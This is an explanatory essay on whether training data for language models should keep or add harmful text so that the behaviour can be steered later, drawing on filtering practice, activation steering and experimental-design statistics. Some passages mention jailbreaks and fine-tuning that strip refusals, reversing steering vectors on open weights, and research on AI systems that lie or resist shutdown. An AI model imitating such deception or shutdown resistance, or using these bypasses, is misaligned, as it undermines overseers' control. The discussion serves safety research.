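# Should training data deliberately include undesirable behaviour so that it can be controlled later?

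## The question and what a reader needs to know first

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web, which includes abuse, instructions for dangerous acts, and stories in which machines turn on their makers. Most developers try to remove some of this material before training. Some researchers argue that removal can backfire, because a model trained on enough bad text forms a clearer internal representation of it, which lets developers suppress the behaviour more precisely. If they are right, developers should leave some undesirable text in the training data and might even do well to add more.

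If a developer removes nearly every insult from a model's training text, the model may produce few insults because it had few to copy. It may also fail to recognise an insult when a user asks it to moderate a forum, and the instruction "do not be insulting" may have little effect, because nothing in the model corresponds closely to what it should avoid. If the developer leaves the insults in, the model may handle both tasks well but be ruder by default. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this dilemma for models that have completed only the first stage of training, where too much toxic text makes the model toxic and too little limits what it can do. They propose judging the training data by how the model behaves after all later adjustments.

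### From raw text to a finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages, two of which matter most here. In pretraining, the model receives text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token. When it predicts wrongly, the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This process takes weeks or months, covers up to trillions of tokens, and produces a base model. A base model continues any text it receives with more of the same kind, whether the text is a recipe or a quarrel.

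Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of a chatbot's manner towards users, including its refusals, comes from this stage.

Developers filter training data before pretraining. *Toxicity of the Commons*, a 2024 paper on open training data, sorts the usual methods into lists of web addresses, lists of words, and classifiers, which are small models that score a document for toxicity. For example, *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, reports excluding pages whose addresses appear on a public blacklist covering categories such as adult sites and malware, then dropping any text in which the ratio of profane words exceeded a set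 limit. Such a filter cannot distinguish a slur from a discussion of the slur. Filtering can also remove individual tokens and keep the rest of the page, as Rathi and Radford (2026) do in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

### Directions, probes and steering

The claim that exposure improves control is about what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. You can picture each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Much research suggests that models encode many concepts as directions in this space, so that the more strongly a passage has some property, the further its point lies along the corresponding direction.

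Researchers look for a direction by training a probe, which is a simple linear classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether people labelled a text toxic or harmless. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain the distinction in an easily readable form, but the model may not rely on it when it writes.

Steering shifts a model's activations along the direction while the model generates text, for instance away from toxicity. Li and colleagues use a version called inference-time intervention, which applies the shift only at selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The operator chooses how strong the shift is. A stronger shift changes the behaviour more, but usually also does more damage to the model's other abilities.

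The damage comes partly from overlap. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of a concept *i* by its entanglement:

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

The vector v(i) is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the activations ten units away from toxicity then also pushes them eight units away from informality, so the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. With a cosine of 0.1, the side effect would be one unit. The formula uses the absolute value because moving along one direction affects an opposite direction as much as an identical one.

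Training on harmful text could make harmful behaviour easier to control by changing how the model represents it. A concept that is rare in the training data may share its direction with more common, unrelated concepts, while more examples may give it its own direction. Steering would then change the behaviour more for the same loss of general ability, which is what greater steerability means here.

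### Three kinds of harmful text

"Harmful data" includes at least toxic text, text that contains hazardous knowledge, and text about AI systems behaving badly. The argument about exposing models to it differs for each kind, though people often discuss them as one thing.

The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) repeats a common definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity depends on how something is said, so people can be toxic about any subject, and a model cannot avoid toxicity by avoiding a topic. It has to separate tone from content, and examples of toxic tone plausibly help it do so.

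Hazardous knowledge is a concern because of what a reader could do with it, even when the text contains nothing offensive. A paper on making a pathogen spread more easily, for example, would pass any profanity filter. A model that lacks such knowledge cannot reveal it, however cleverly someone asks. Refusing also requires less knowledge here, since a model may need only to recognise the topic. The difficulty is knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which draw on much of the same material.

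Text about misbehaving AI ranges from science fiction to technical papers on deceptive models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studies the possibility that such text becomes self-fulfilling. Post-training and prompts tell a model that it is an AI assistant. If most of what it has absorbed about AI systems shows them lying or resisting shutdown, it may behave the same way. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when it takes on a given persona. The harm here comes from what the model expects of the character it is playing, rather than from a tone or skill it has learned. Yet the same documents might help a model recognise deception in another system, so the way a text frames the misconduct it describes may matter a great deal.

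For these reasons, a finding about one kind of text does not necessarily apply to the others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out whole scientific domains can build fairly durable safeguards, but filtering for toxicity and similar propensities does not. They add that precise comparisons are hard because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

### The case for removing and the case for keeping

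Rathi and Radford give the central reason for filtering training data, which is that a base model's capabilities are extremely hard to remove. Post-training can teach the model to refuse, but a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals) or some further fine-tuning can bring the capability back. Casper and colleagues explain why this matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off any external safety filter and fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

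Li and colleagues start from much the same observation but draw the opposite conclusion. Earlier studies had persuaded them that post-training bypasses a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text without removing them. They reason that if the knowledge will survive anyway, developers should make it distinct enough to detect and steer. Rathi and Radford describe a related worry, that a model may need to "know" a thing to respond to it properly, but they dispute this for hazardous knowledge.

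Both sides accept that post-training rarely erases what pretraining put in. Much of the remaining disagreement is about who will run the model. A company that runs it on its own servers can use a clean direction for toxicity to steer the model away from toxic output. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the steering out, or reverse its sign to make the model more toxic, and the clean direction would work equally well for that. This risk may be tolerable for rude language, but it is much harder to accept for information about pathogens.

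Other objections to filtering don't concern internal representations. One is that filters make mistakes that affect some groups more than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four pretraining filters and three systems that screen text at run time. They found that these systems significantly over-flagged sentences that mention transgender people, women and Central Americans, while the filters often missed explicit hate speech. Human annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. That figure is rough, because it rests on two student annotators and a sample weighted towards cases where the systems disagreed, but even a much lower figure would count against the filters. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that tools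 that remove dangerous text can also remove a historical event or a viewpoint.

These last objections support using better filters or fewer of them, but not adding harmful text on purpose, which is a much stronger proposal than leaving in whatever the web contains.

### What developers do

Rathi and Radford report that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of their training data for safety. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the typical method as simple rules that remove a small amount of material, such as pages from particular web addresses or with explicit profanity. Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) identified eight filtering strategies in 55 technical reports, including toxicity classifiers, address blacklists and human review. Recent reports tended to describe their filtering only in general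 terms, and the survey lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, under "not mentioned".

A current example is Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a pretraining run on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It plans to add detection tailored to individual harms for future models. In post-training, though, Reflection deliberately includes harmful material. Some of its training conversations contain earlier turns that break the rules, and the model trains only on the last turn, in which it recovers and refuses. So even a developer that filters its data may want its model to be exposed to bad behaviour at some point in training, under conditions that discourage imitation.

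European policy also favours filtering. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Filtering and cleaning training data is the first example mitigation listed in its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies are also asked to report the limits of their mitigations. The chapter's example of such a limit is that training on examples of undesirable behaviour might make that behaviour harder to identify later.

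Meta took a different approach with its Llama 2 models, excluding certain sites full of personal information but doing no additional filtering (*Llama 2*, 2023). Its researchers wanted the models to be usable for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and they wanted to avoid the accidental "demographic erasure" that over-scrubbing can cause. They also expected the models to need fewer examples during safety tuning. This last reason is the closest any of these developers comes to the argument from control, but Meta's team presented it as an observation, without a controlled comparison. They speculated that the light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than rival models on toxicity measures, and they warned against deploying the models without significant safety tuning.

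A classifier rated only about 0.2 per cent of the documents in Meta's English-language data as more likely toxic than not. Llama 2 is therefore a precedent for leaving a small amount of toxic text in training data, but not for adding any.

### Choosing examples and choosing trial runs

Experimental design is the branch of statistics concerned with how to choose which observations to collect when each one uses resources. It can apply to this debate in two places, and an argument that works in one may fail in the other.

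A developer can treat each training document as an observation in a statistical experiment, and choose documents that teach a model some distinction, say between an insult and blunt criticism, in as few tokens as possible. A few well-chosen insults might teach this distinction better than a thousand neutral pages. But training differs from an ordinary experiment because the examples also change how the model behaves. A chemist doesn't become more dangerous by measuring a reaction at a dangerous temperature, whereas a model in pretraining learns to predict an insult, and therefore to produce it, in the same step in which it learns what an insult is.

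A developer can also use experimental design to choose which trial models to train. Here each observation is an entire training run, and it is the developer who learns from it. Reflection works this way when it considers a change to its data mixture. It trains a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the weights in use for any one token), before committing to the full model at 23 billion. For the existing recipe it fits a curve

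L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power spent on training, L is the prediction error on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the runs. For each proposed change, Reflection then works out how much computing power the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error, and divides that by what the new recipe used. A ratio above one is an improvement, although the company treats differences of 5 per cent or less as noise. It also shrinks the data available to the small models, so that each source repeats about as often as it will in the final run.

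Reflection accepts a change if it reliably improves this ratio without harming training stability or performance on standard tests. A developer who built a ladder on those criteria would not learn whether training on harmful text makes a model easier to control. To find out, the developer would have to steer or post-train every trial model and measure the outcome.

The two uses also call for different doses, where dose means the share of harmful text among the training tokens. Someone studying how behaviour changes with dose should train models on a wide range of doses, including some too high for any product, since the trial models can be discarded. Li and colleagues trained small Olmo-1B models on increasing shares of text from the forum 4chan. They went up to 25 per cent to be sure of capturing the best dose, and advised against using that much in practice.

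## What optimal design theory says about extreme examples

When fitting a straight line, a learner can estimate the trend most precisely from examples at the two ends of the range. The advice to train trial models on a wide range of doses comes from this result. Applied to the documents inside a single corpus, it also gives the simplest mathematical case for keeping extreme text. The result is sound, but it rests on several assumptions, and some of them fail for language models.

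### Fitting a straight line

Suppose that x measures how hostile a text is, from −1 for courteous to +1 for vicious, and that y is how offensive readers find it. Suppose also that y follows a straight line in x, apart from some noise:

y = a + bx + e

Here a is the offence caused by a text in the middle of the scale, b is the slope, and e is a random error with variance s², independent from one text to the next. A learner who sees n rated texts can estimate the slope by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The formula is

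estimate of b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. To find the error in this estimate, replace each yᵢ by a + bxᵢ + eᵢ. The a drops out, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and the terms in b reduce to b itself:

estimate of b = b + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

So the estimate is right on average, and its error is a weighted sum of the noise terms. For independent errors the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight, which leaves

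variance of the estimate = s² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Nobody can choose the noise, but whoever picks the texts controls the denominator, and it grows as the texts move away from their average.

With half the texts at −1 and half at +1, every squared deviation is 1, so the sum is n and the variance is s²/n, the lowest possible on this range. Texts spread evenly from −1 to +1 have an average squared deviation of 1/3, so the variance is 3s²/n. If a filter lets through only texts between −1 and −0.8, again spread evenly, the range shrinks by a factor of ten and the average squared deviation by a factor of a hundred, so the variance rises to 300s²/n. The developer would need 300 times as many texts to learn the slope as precisely as from texts split between the two ends.

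No developer proposes a corpus that is half abuse. If a share p of the texts has x = +1 and the rest have x = −1, the average of x is 2p − 1, and the average squared deviation is 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p). This is the information about the slope, as a fraction of the maximum that n texts can give.

| Share at the vicious end | Information, % of maximum | Gain from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
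| 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 36 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 75 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 |

The returns diminish steadily. Going from nothing to 10 per cent yields over a third of the maximum, while going from 40 to 50 per cent adds only 4 percentage points.

These percentages hold the total number of texts fixed, which is natural in a laboratory, where every observation costs money, but less natural for a web corpus. The slope is half the difference between the average ratings at the two ends, so its variance is also

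(s²/4) × (1/number at +1 + 1/number at −1)

When courteous text is plentiful, the second fraction is close to zero and precision depends almost entirely on the number of vicious texts. A million texts, 1 per cent of them vicious, give about as precise an estimate of the slope as a balanced set of 40,000. Pretraining corpora are so large that even a very small share of vicious text contains a great many examples. For a learner this simple, the formula therefore supports including enough extreme text for a precise estimate, which may be only a tiny share of the corpus.

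### Several unknowns at once

A line has two unknowns, and a design that is good for one may be poor for the other. Statisticians keep track of this with the information matrix. Describe each text by a list of features f(x), which for a straight line is (1, x), and let wᵢ be the share of texts placed at xᵢ. The matrix, for one text on average and with the noise variance left out, is

M = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ

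For the line, M has the rows (1, average of x) and (average of x, average of x²). Multiplying its inverse by s²/n gives the variances and covariance of the estimates of a and b. The determinant of M is the variance of x across the texts, which is again 4p(1 − p) for the two-ended designs.

To rank designs, one has to boil the matrix down to a single number, and the right number depends on the purpose. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, survey the standard choices, which go by letters. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, and so makes the joint confidence region for all the unknowns as small as possible. A c-optimal design minimises the variance of one chosen combination of unknowns, such as the slope. The other two criteria below concern predictions. The variance of the predicted rating at x is (s²/n) × d(x), where

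d(x) = f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of d(x) over the range, and an I-optimal design minimises the average value. The designs above compare as follows, with variances in units of s²/n.

| Design | Variance of slope | Worst prediction variance (G) | Average prediction variance (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Even spread from −1 to +1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
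| 10% at +1, rest at −1 | 2.8 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1% at +1, rest at −1 | 25 | 100 | 34 |
| Even spread from −1 to −0.8 | 300 | 1,084 | 344 |

The filtered design in the last row does very badly at the vicious end, but at x = −0.9, in the middle of its own data, its prediction variance is 1, lower than the balanced design's. Whether the filtering matters therefore depends on where the learner will have to predict. A developer worried about ordinary users might care about the average variance, weighted towards ordinary text, while one who expects attackers to search for the model's weakest point has more reason to care about the worst case.

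The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith founded this field with a dissertation published in 1918, in which she worked out G-optimal designs for polynomial curves up to the sixth degree. The central theorem came four decades later. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that for a model with k unknowns the following conditions amount to the same thing:

- the design maximises the determinant of M;
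- the design minimises the largest value of d(x);
- the largest value of d(x) is exactly k.

So the design that estimates the unknowns most precisely also has the smallest worst-case prediction error, provided that the noise is the same everywhere and the model is right. The maximum of d(x) can never be lower than k, because d(x) always averages k over a design's own points. For the design with half the texts at each end, d(x) = 1 + x². Its maximum is 2, which equals the number of unknowns in the line, so no design can beat it on either criterion. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the theorem a "design compass", since anyone can check a proposed design by plotting one curve, without comparing it to every other design.

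If every text has the same x, M is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. Every line through the average point then fits equally well, so the slope cannot be identified, however many more texts are added at that x. Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023), in *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, therefore give a design with a singular matrix a score of minus infinity. If a filter leaves texts between −1 and −0.8, the slope can still be learned, but doing so takes much more data. Real filters miss some texts, so they probably resemble this case more often than the singular one.

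Bayesian statisticians can work with a singular M because, as Huan and colleagues explain, a prior distribution over the unknowns adds a second matrix to the one from the data, and the sum has an inverse. But in directions where the data provide no information, the answer comes entirely from the prior.

### Where the ends are the wrong place to look

Suppose readers object to vicious text but not to courteous or blunt text. Let x run from −1 for courteous text, through 0 for blunt text, to +1 for the most vicious, and let offensiveness be y = x + x², which is 0, 0 and 2 at those three points. A model trained only on the two ends will fit the line y = 1 + x, which passes through both. It will then rate blunt criticism at 1, half as offensive as the most vicious text, although readers do not mind it at all.

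More data from the ends, x = −1 and x = 1, cannot reveal that a straight line is the wrong model. In the model y = a + bx + cx², the features are (1, x, x²), and x² equals 1 at both ends, so the first and last features are identical. The data determine b and the sum a + c, but not a and c separately. The information matrix is singular again, even though the design was optimal for the line.

The cure is to include texts from the middle. Engineers use centre points for the same purpose: in the handbook page NIST's *Response surface designs*, from the US standards agency, the sign of no curvature is that the response at the centre roughly equals the average of the outer runs. For the quadratic model the D-optimal design puts a third of the texts at each of −1, 0 and +1. The equivalence theorem confirms it, because the prediction variance works out as

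d(x) = 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²)

which never exceeds 3, the number of unknowns. The price is a less precise slope, with variance 1.5s²/n, since only two-thirds of the texts now lie at the ends.

This design has three points and three unknowns, so the curve can pass through all three averages whatever they are, and the results can't reveal a more complicated shape. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, note that designs with as few points as unknowns provide no way to check the model.

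Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, works out how much variance increases when a design protects against a wrong model. In one example, a straight line is fitted using 40 equally spaced values of x, while the true relation may depart from the line by a limited amount. Placing all the observations at the two ends gives the lowest average prediction variance. Spreading them evenly raises that variance by about 48 per cent but cuts the worst-case squared bias to a twentieth. Wiens also proves that the compromises between the two designs each have the smallest possible variance for their level of worst-case bias. By this reasoning, a corpus with the full range of tones, including the mildly rude and the sarcastic, is a better choice than politeness plus a block of concentrated abuse, unless the developer is very sure of the shape of the relation.

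Yes-or-no outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose the learner has to predict whether a reader will call a text toxic, and the probability μ of a yes follows the logistic model

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = a + bx

where x can now take any value. Atkinson and Woods show that the information from one observation is proportional to μ(1 − μ). That is 0.25 when readers split evenly and 0.01 when 99 per cent of them agree. They recall an experiment from 1935 on how much insecticide it takes to kill beetles. An amount that kills every beetle reveals little about how mortality rises with the amount, and likewise a text that everybody calls toxic reveals little about where readers draw the line.

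The best points balance this loss against the advantage of distance. Suppose a = 0 and b = 1, with half the texts at x and half at −x. The square root of the determinant is then x × μ(1 − μ). Raising x lowers μ(1 − μ), and the product peaks at x = 1.54, where the probability is 0.82 at the upper point and 0.18 at the lower. The most useful examples are therefore texts that about one in five or four in five readers would call toxic. Atkinson and Woods suggest, as a general guide, that an informative experiment should keep the probability between 0.15 and 0.85.

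These points depend on the slope, which the learner doesn't know. For a slope of 0.5 the best points are ±3.09, and for a slope of 2 they are ±0.77. If a developer designs for a slope of 0.5 and the true slope is 2, the design is only 5.7 per cent efficient, so it needs about 17 times as many texts as the best design. Designing for a slope of 2 when the true slope is 0.5 gives an efficiency of 41.5 per cent, so it needs about 2.4 times as many. In this case, choosing examples that are too extreme adds far more to the number of texts needed than choosing examples that are too mild.

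To deal with the unknown slope, statisticians average over plausible values, guard against the worst one, or run a few trials, re-estimate the slope and choose again. The last approach is the idea behind active learning. Some models don't have this problem. For a family of one-factor models of positive quantities, *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) proves that equal weights at the two ends are best whatever the parameters are.

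Filtering changes the best design for a logistic model. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) covers the case in which every available point lies on one side of the even-odds mark, as it would if a filter removed every text more likely toxic than not. There is then a best design with only two points, one at the edge of the permitted range nearest that mark. So a developer who must filter should take particular care to keep the borderline texts just inside the cutoff, which a cautious filter with a low threshold would remove.

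### Targets that need no extremes

All these designs assume that the learner needs the whole line or curve. If it only has to predict ratings at x = −1, because it will only ever see courteous text, the c-optimal design puts every text at −1. The slope is then unidentifiable because the information matrix is singular, but the prediction at −1 has variance s²/n. Moving half the texts to the vicious end would make the slope identifiable but double the variance of that prediction.

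Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues (2024), in *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning*, turn this idea into a general method. The user names the quantities to predict and the precision required. From these the method computes a matrix J, the information about the parameters that such precision demands. Each candidate observation m supplies a matrix Iₘ. The method then finds weights wₘ, none of them negative, that solve

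minimise Σ wₘ subject to Σ wₘIₘ − J having no negative eigenvalue

The condition means that the chosen data carry at least as much information as is required by the target in every direction of parameter space. They don't need to carry any in directions where the target requires none. Minimising the sum of the observations' weights tends to set most of them to zero, and the observations with nonzero weights are the ones worth collecting.

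Kurniawan and colleagues tested the method on physical models. One was a 15-parameter model of the forces between atoms in molybdenum disulphide. They wanted to predict the material's energy under strain to within 10 per cent, and seven of 2,000 candidate atomic configurations were enough. In a simulated shallow ocean, they could locate two sound sources with receivers at only 5 per cent of the possible sites. They didn't have to determine every property of the seabed first, only the combinations of properties that affected the answer.

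For harmful text, the need for extreme examples therefore depends on what the model has to do. A model that moderates a forum has to judge vicious text, so its target includes such text and the training data must be informative about it. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may only need to recognise the topic. That is a much coarser target than knowing the contents of a laboratory protocol, and ordinary biology text might be enough to teach it. A developer who says "the model must understand what it should avoid" hasn't yet specified a target, because they haven't said how detailed that understanding must be.

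Information about an extreme can also come from examples that are not extreme themselves. Huang and colleagues study groups that pool their data, such as national registries of rare cancers, where each group cares mainly about its own population. They restrict the information matrix to the directions that matter for one group and find that this restricted matrix grows when other groups contribute similar cases. Court reports about harassment, moderation guidelines and dictionary entries for slurs might inform a model about abuse in the same way, without being abusive. How much they help would depend on how much their features overlap with those of actual abuse.

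### How much of this carries over to language models

The theory transfers best to work on a model that has finished training. A researcher training a probe chooses which texts to feed in without changing the model, which is close to the textbook setting. The usual way to compute a steering direction is even a two-ended design. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, took 50 pairs of prompts that contrasted on a trait such as politeness and averaged the differences between their activations. But researchers can write such prompts after training, so needing them is no reason to put more abuse in the pretraining corpus.

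Pretraining itself departs from the textbook in more serious ways, including the number of unknowns. Shoham and Avron (2020), in *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning*, analyse linear models with more parameters than examples. Infinitely many settings of the parameters then fit the data perfectly, the information matrix is always singular, and the classical criteria no longer work. Prediction error includes both the variance that classical designs minimise and a bias from whatever part of the true relation lies in directions the data don't cover. A classical design did poorly in this regime in an experiment with 100-dimensional synthetic data, so Shoham and Avron had to develop a criterion that counts both kinds of error.

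The bias term gives some reason to keep harmful text, because a corpus without any could provide no data along a relevant direction. But the term weights each direction by how much it varies among the inputs the model will face, so a direction that rarely comes up in use adds little to average error.

A language model's weights are unidentifiable even when training examples outnumber parameters, as they do in large pretraining runs. Reflection's Beam, for example, had about a thousand training tokens for each active parameter. One reason is that swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Many other combinations of weights probably have almost no effect on the output, a situation that Kurniawan and colleagues call "sloppy". In the models they describe, the eigenvalues of the information matrix range over many orders of magnitude,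 yet the predictions can still be precise. Estimating every weight as precisely as possible would therefore be a pointless goal for a language model. A design criterion has to concern behaviour, as G-, I- and c-optimality and information matching do.

The directions used for steering may not be unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that, for small shifts, if some directions in activation space have no effect on the output, adding them to a steering vector gives an equally good one. They then tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five traits. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length one made a negligible difference on average. Two standard ways of extracting a direction gave vectors with cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, yet the steered outputs scored much alike. This result is hard to interpret, because even vectors pointing in largely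 opposite directions would score alike if neither moved the output much. If the general finding holds, though, it complicates using entanglement to measure control, since the overlap between toxicity and informality would depend partly on which of several workable directions the researcher happened to extract.

A deeper difference is that design theory takes the features as given. Somebody decides in advance that x measures hostility, and the data are used only to estimate how y depends on x. A language model in pretraining, however, has to form its own scale of hostility, if it forms one at all. Attempts to extend the theory to neural networks tend to keep the assumption of fixed features. Shoham and Avron use an approximation that treats a network as a model with fixed features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) applies the Kiefer–Wolfowitz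 theorem to a type of post-training and also starts from a given feature map.

The argument that exposure improves control is mainly about this construction, because it relies on more examples giving a concept its own direction. The formulas in this section neither imply that nor rule it out. In the straight-line model, precision depends on the number of extreme texts once ordinary text is plentiful. The features a network learns might instead depend on the share of extreme texts, because the activations have limited room for concepts and representing a frequent one reduces the prediction error more often. If so, a huge corpus with a tiny share of extreme texts could contain plenty of examples and still leave the concept entangled. Only experiments on trained models can settle whether the number or the share matters.

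Finally, a language model copies the distribution of its data as well as estimating from it. In the regression, the experimenter chooses how often each x occurs, and the estimate of the slope stays right on average whatever the choice. In pretraining, those frequencies are part of what the model learns. Suppose a share p of the continuations of some prompt are abusive, and the model gives abuse a probability q. Its average prediction error, in the measure that pretraining minimises, is

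−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = p. The balanced design that is best for learning the slope would thus produce a model that continues such a prompt with abuse half the time. Real models take account of what came before, so the damage would be greater after a quarrel than after a recipe, but the pressure to match the data is the same in each context.

A toy calculation shows how this changes the best dose. Let the benefit of a share p be the information it brings, 4p(1 − p), and let the cost be λp, where λ expresses how much the developer minds abusive output by default. The difference is largest at

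p = (4 − λ)/8

With λ = 1 the best share is 37.5 per cent, with λ = 3 it is 12.5 per cent, and with λ at 4 or above it is zero. These figures can't be applied to a real model, since nobody has measured λ and the benefit may follow a different curve. Post-training could also lower λ by removing some of the default abuse, as Li and colleagues' proposal requires. Even in a real model, though, each added text brings less benefit as the share grows, while the harm it does doesn't shrink, so if imitation does any harm, the best share is lower than it would be for estimation alone.

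## What statistics says about over-sampling rare cases

An epidemiologist who followed a random sample of people to study a rare disease would spend most of the budget on people who stay healthy. The usual alternative is case-control sampling, which compares all the available patients (the cases) with a modest random sample of people without the disease (the controls). Statisticians have studied this deliberate over-representation of cases for decades and know exactly how it affects a simple model. Their results are more relevant to harmful text than optimal design is, because the learner here estimates both how common the rare outcome is and what predicts it.

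### A known error in the base rate

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended that political scientists over-sample rare cases. Their example has 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of the records are of pairs at war. Most pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, have so little to do with each other that their peace reveals almost nothing. A researcher adding a new variable could collect it for all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and save about 99 per cent of the cost.

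To see what this does to a logistic model, suppose that the log-odds of a text being toxic are a + bx, where x is some feature of the text. A developer keeps each toxic text with probability k₁ and each harmless text with probability k₀, regardless of x. By Bayes' rule, the odds among the kept texts are the true odds multiplied by k₁/k₀, so

log-odds in the sample = a + ln(k₁/k₀) + bx

The slope b is the same as before. A model fitted to the sample will be right about how much each feature raises the odds of toxicity and wrong only about the intercept, which sets the base rate. King and Zeng remove the error by subtraction. If τ is the true share of toxic texts and ȳ is their share in the sample, then

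corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

If the true toxic share is 1 per cent and half the sample is toxic, the correction is ln(99 × 1) = 4.6. If only 10 per cent of the sample is toxic, the correction is ln(99 × 1/9) = ln 11 = 2.4. The table gives the probabilities a model would produce without the correction.

| Toxic share of sample | Intercept too high by | Text with true probability 1% | Text with true probability 10% |
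|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.7 | 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 50% | 92% |

This is a clear example of the trade-off that Li and colleagues propose for toxic text. Over-sampling gives a more precise estimate of the slope for a given number of texts, but it distorts the intercept, which somebody must later correct by subtraction. In a language model, the slope would correspond to how well the model distinguishes abuse from bluntness, the intercept to how readily it produces abuse, and the subtraction to post-training.

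The subtraction works only if the developer selects texts by their label alone. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, point out that if selection also depends on x, the same derivation holds but the shift is a function of x instead of a constant. Suppose a developer adds toxic posts taken mainly from political forums. The model's log-odds of abuse will rise more in political arguments than in recipes, and no single correction will restore the default. Post-training would have to learn a different correction for each context, including ones nobody thought to test.

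King and Zeng also warn against drawing cases and controls from different places. If a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the whole population, the groups will also differ in how readily they see a doctor. One remedy is to take the controls from people who had the same test and turned out healthy. Similarly, if all the toxic text comes from one forum and all the harmless text from elsewhere, a model could tell them apart by the forum's slang. Including harmless posts from the same forum would make that shortcut less useful.

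### New cases and repeated cases

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that logistic models of very rare outcomes behave like the straight line in this respect: precision depends on the number of cases. Most of the controls can go without any loss, as long as many more controls than cases remain. When the features predict the outcome only weakly, Wang's formulas imply that the variance is proportional to

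1 + (number of cases / number of controls)

The variance with one control per case is therefore twice what it would be with unlimited controls, while with five per case it is only 20 per cent higher than with unlimited controls. So King and Zeng advise researchers to collect no more than about two to five controls per case in most studies. With five controls for every war, their data set would shrink to 6,252 records, about 2 per cent of the original.

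A pretraining corpus already has far more than five harmless texts for each toxic one. Deleting harmless text would raise the toxic share, but only new toxic texts would make the slope more precise. Wang also analyses the common practice of repeating cases already in the data, and finds that it can make the estimates less precise. In Wang's set-up, the number of times each case repeats is random, so some cases arbitrarily count for more than others.

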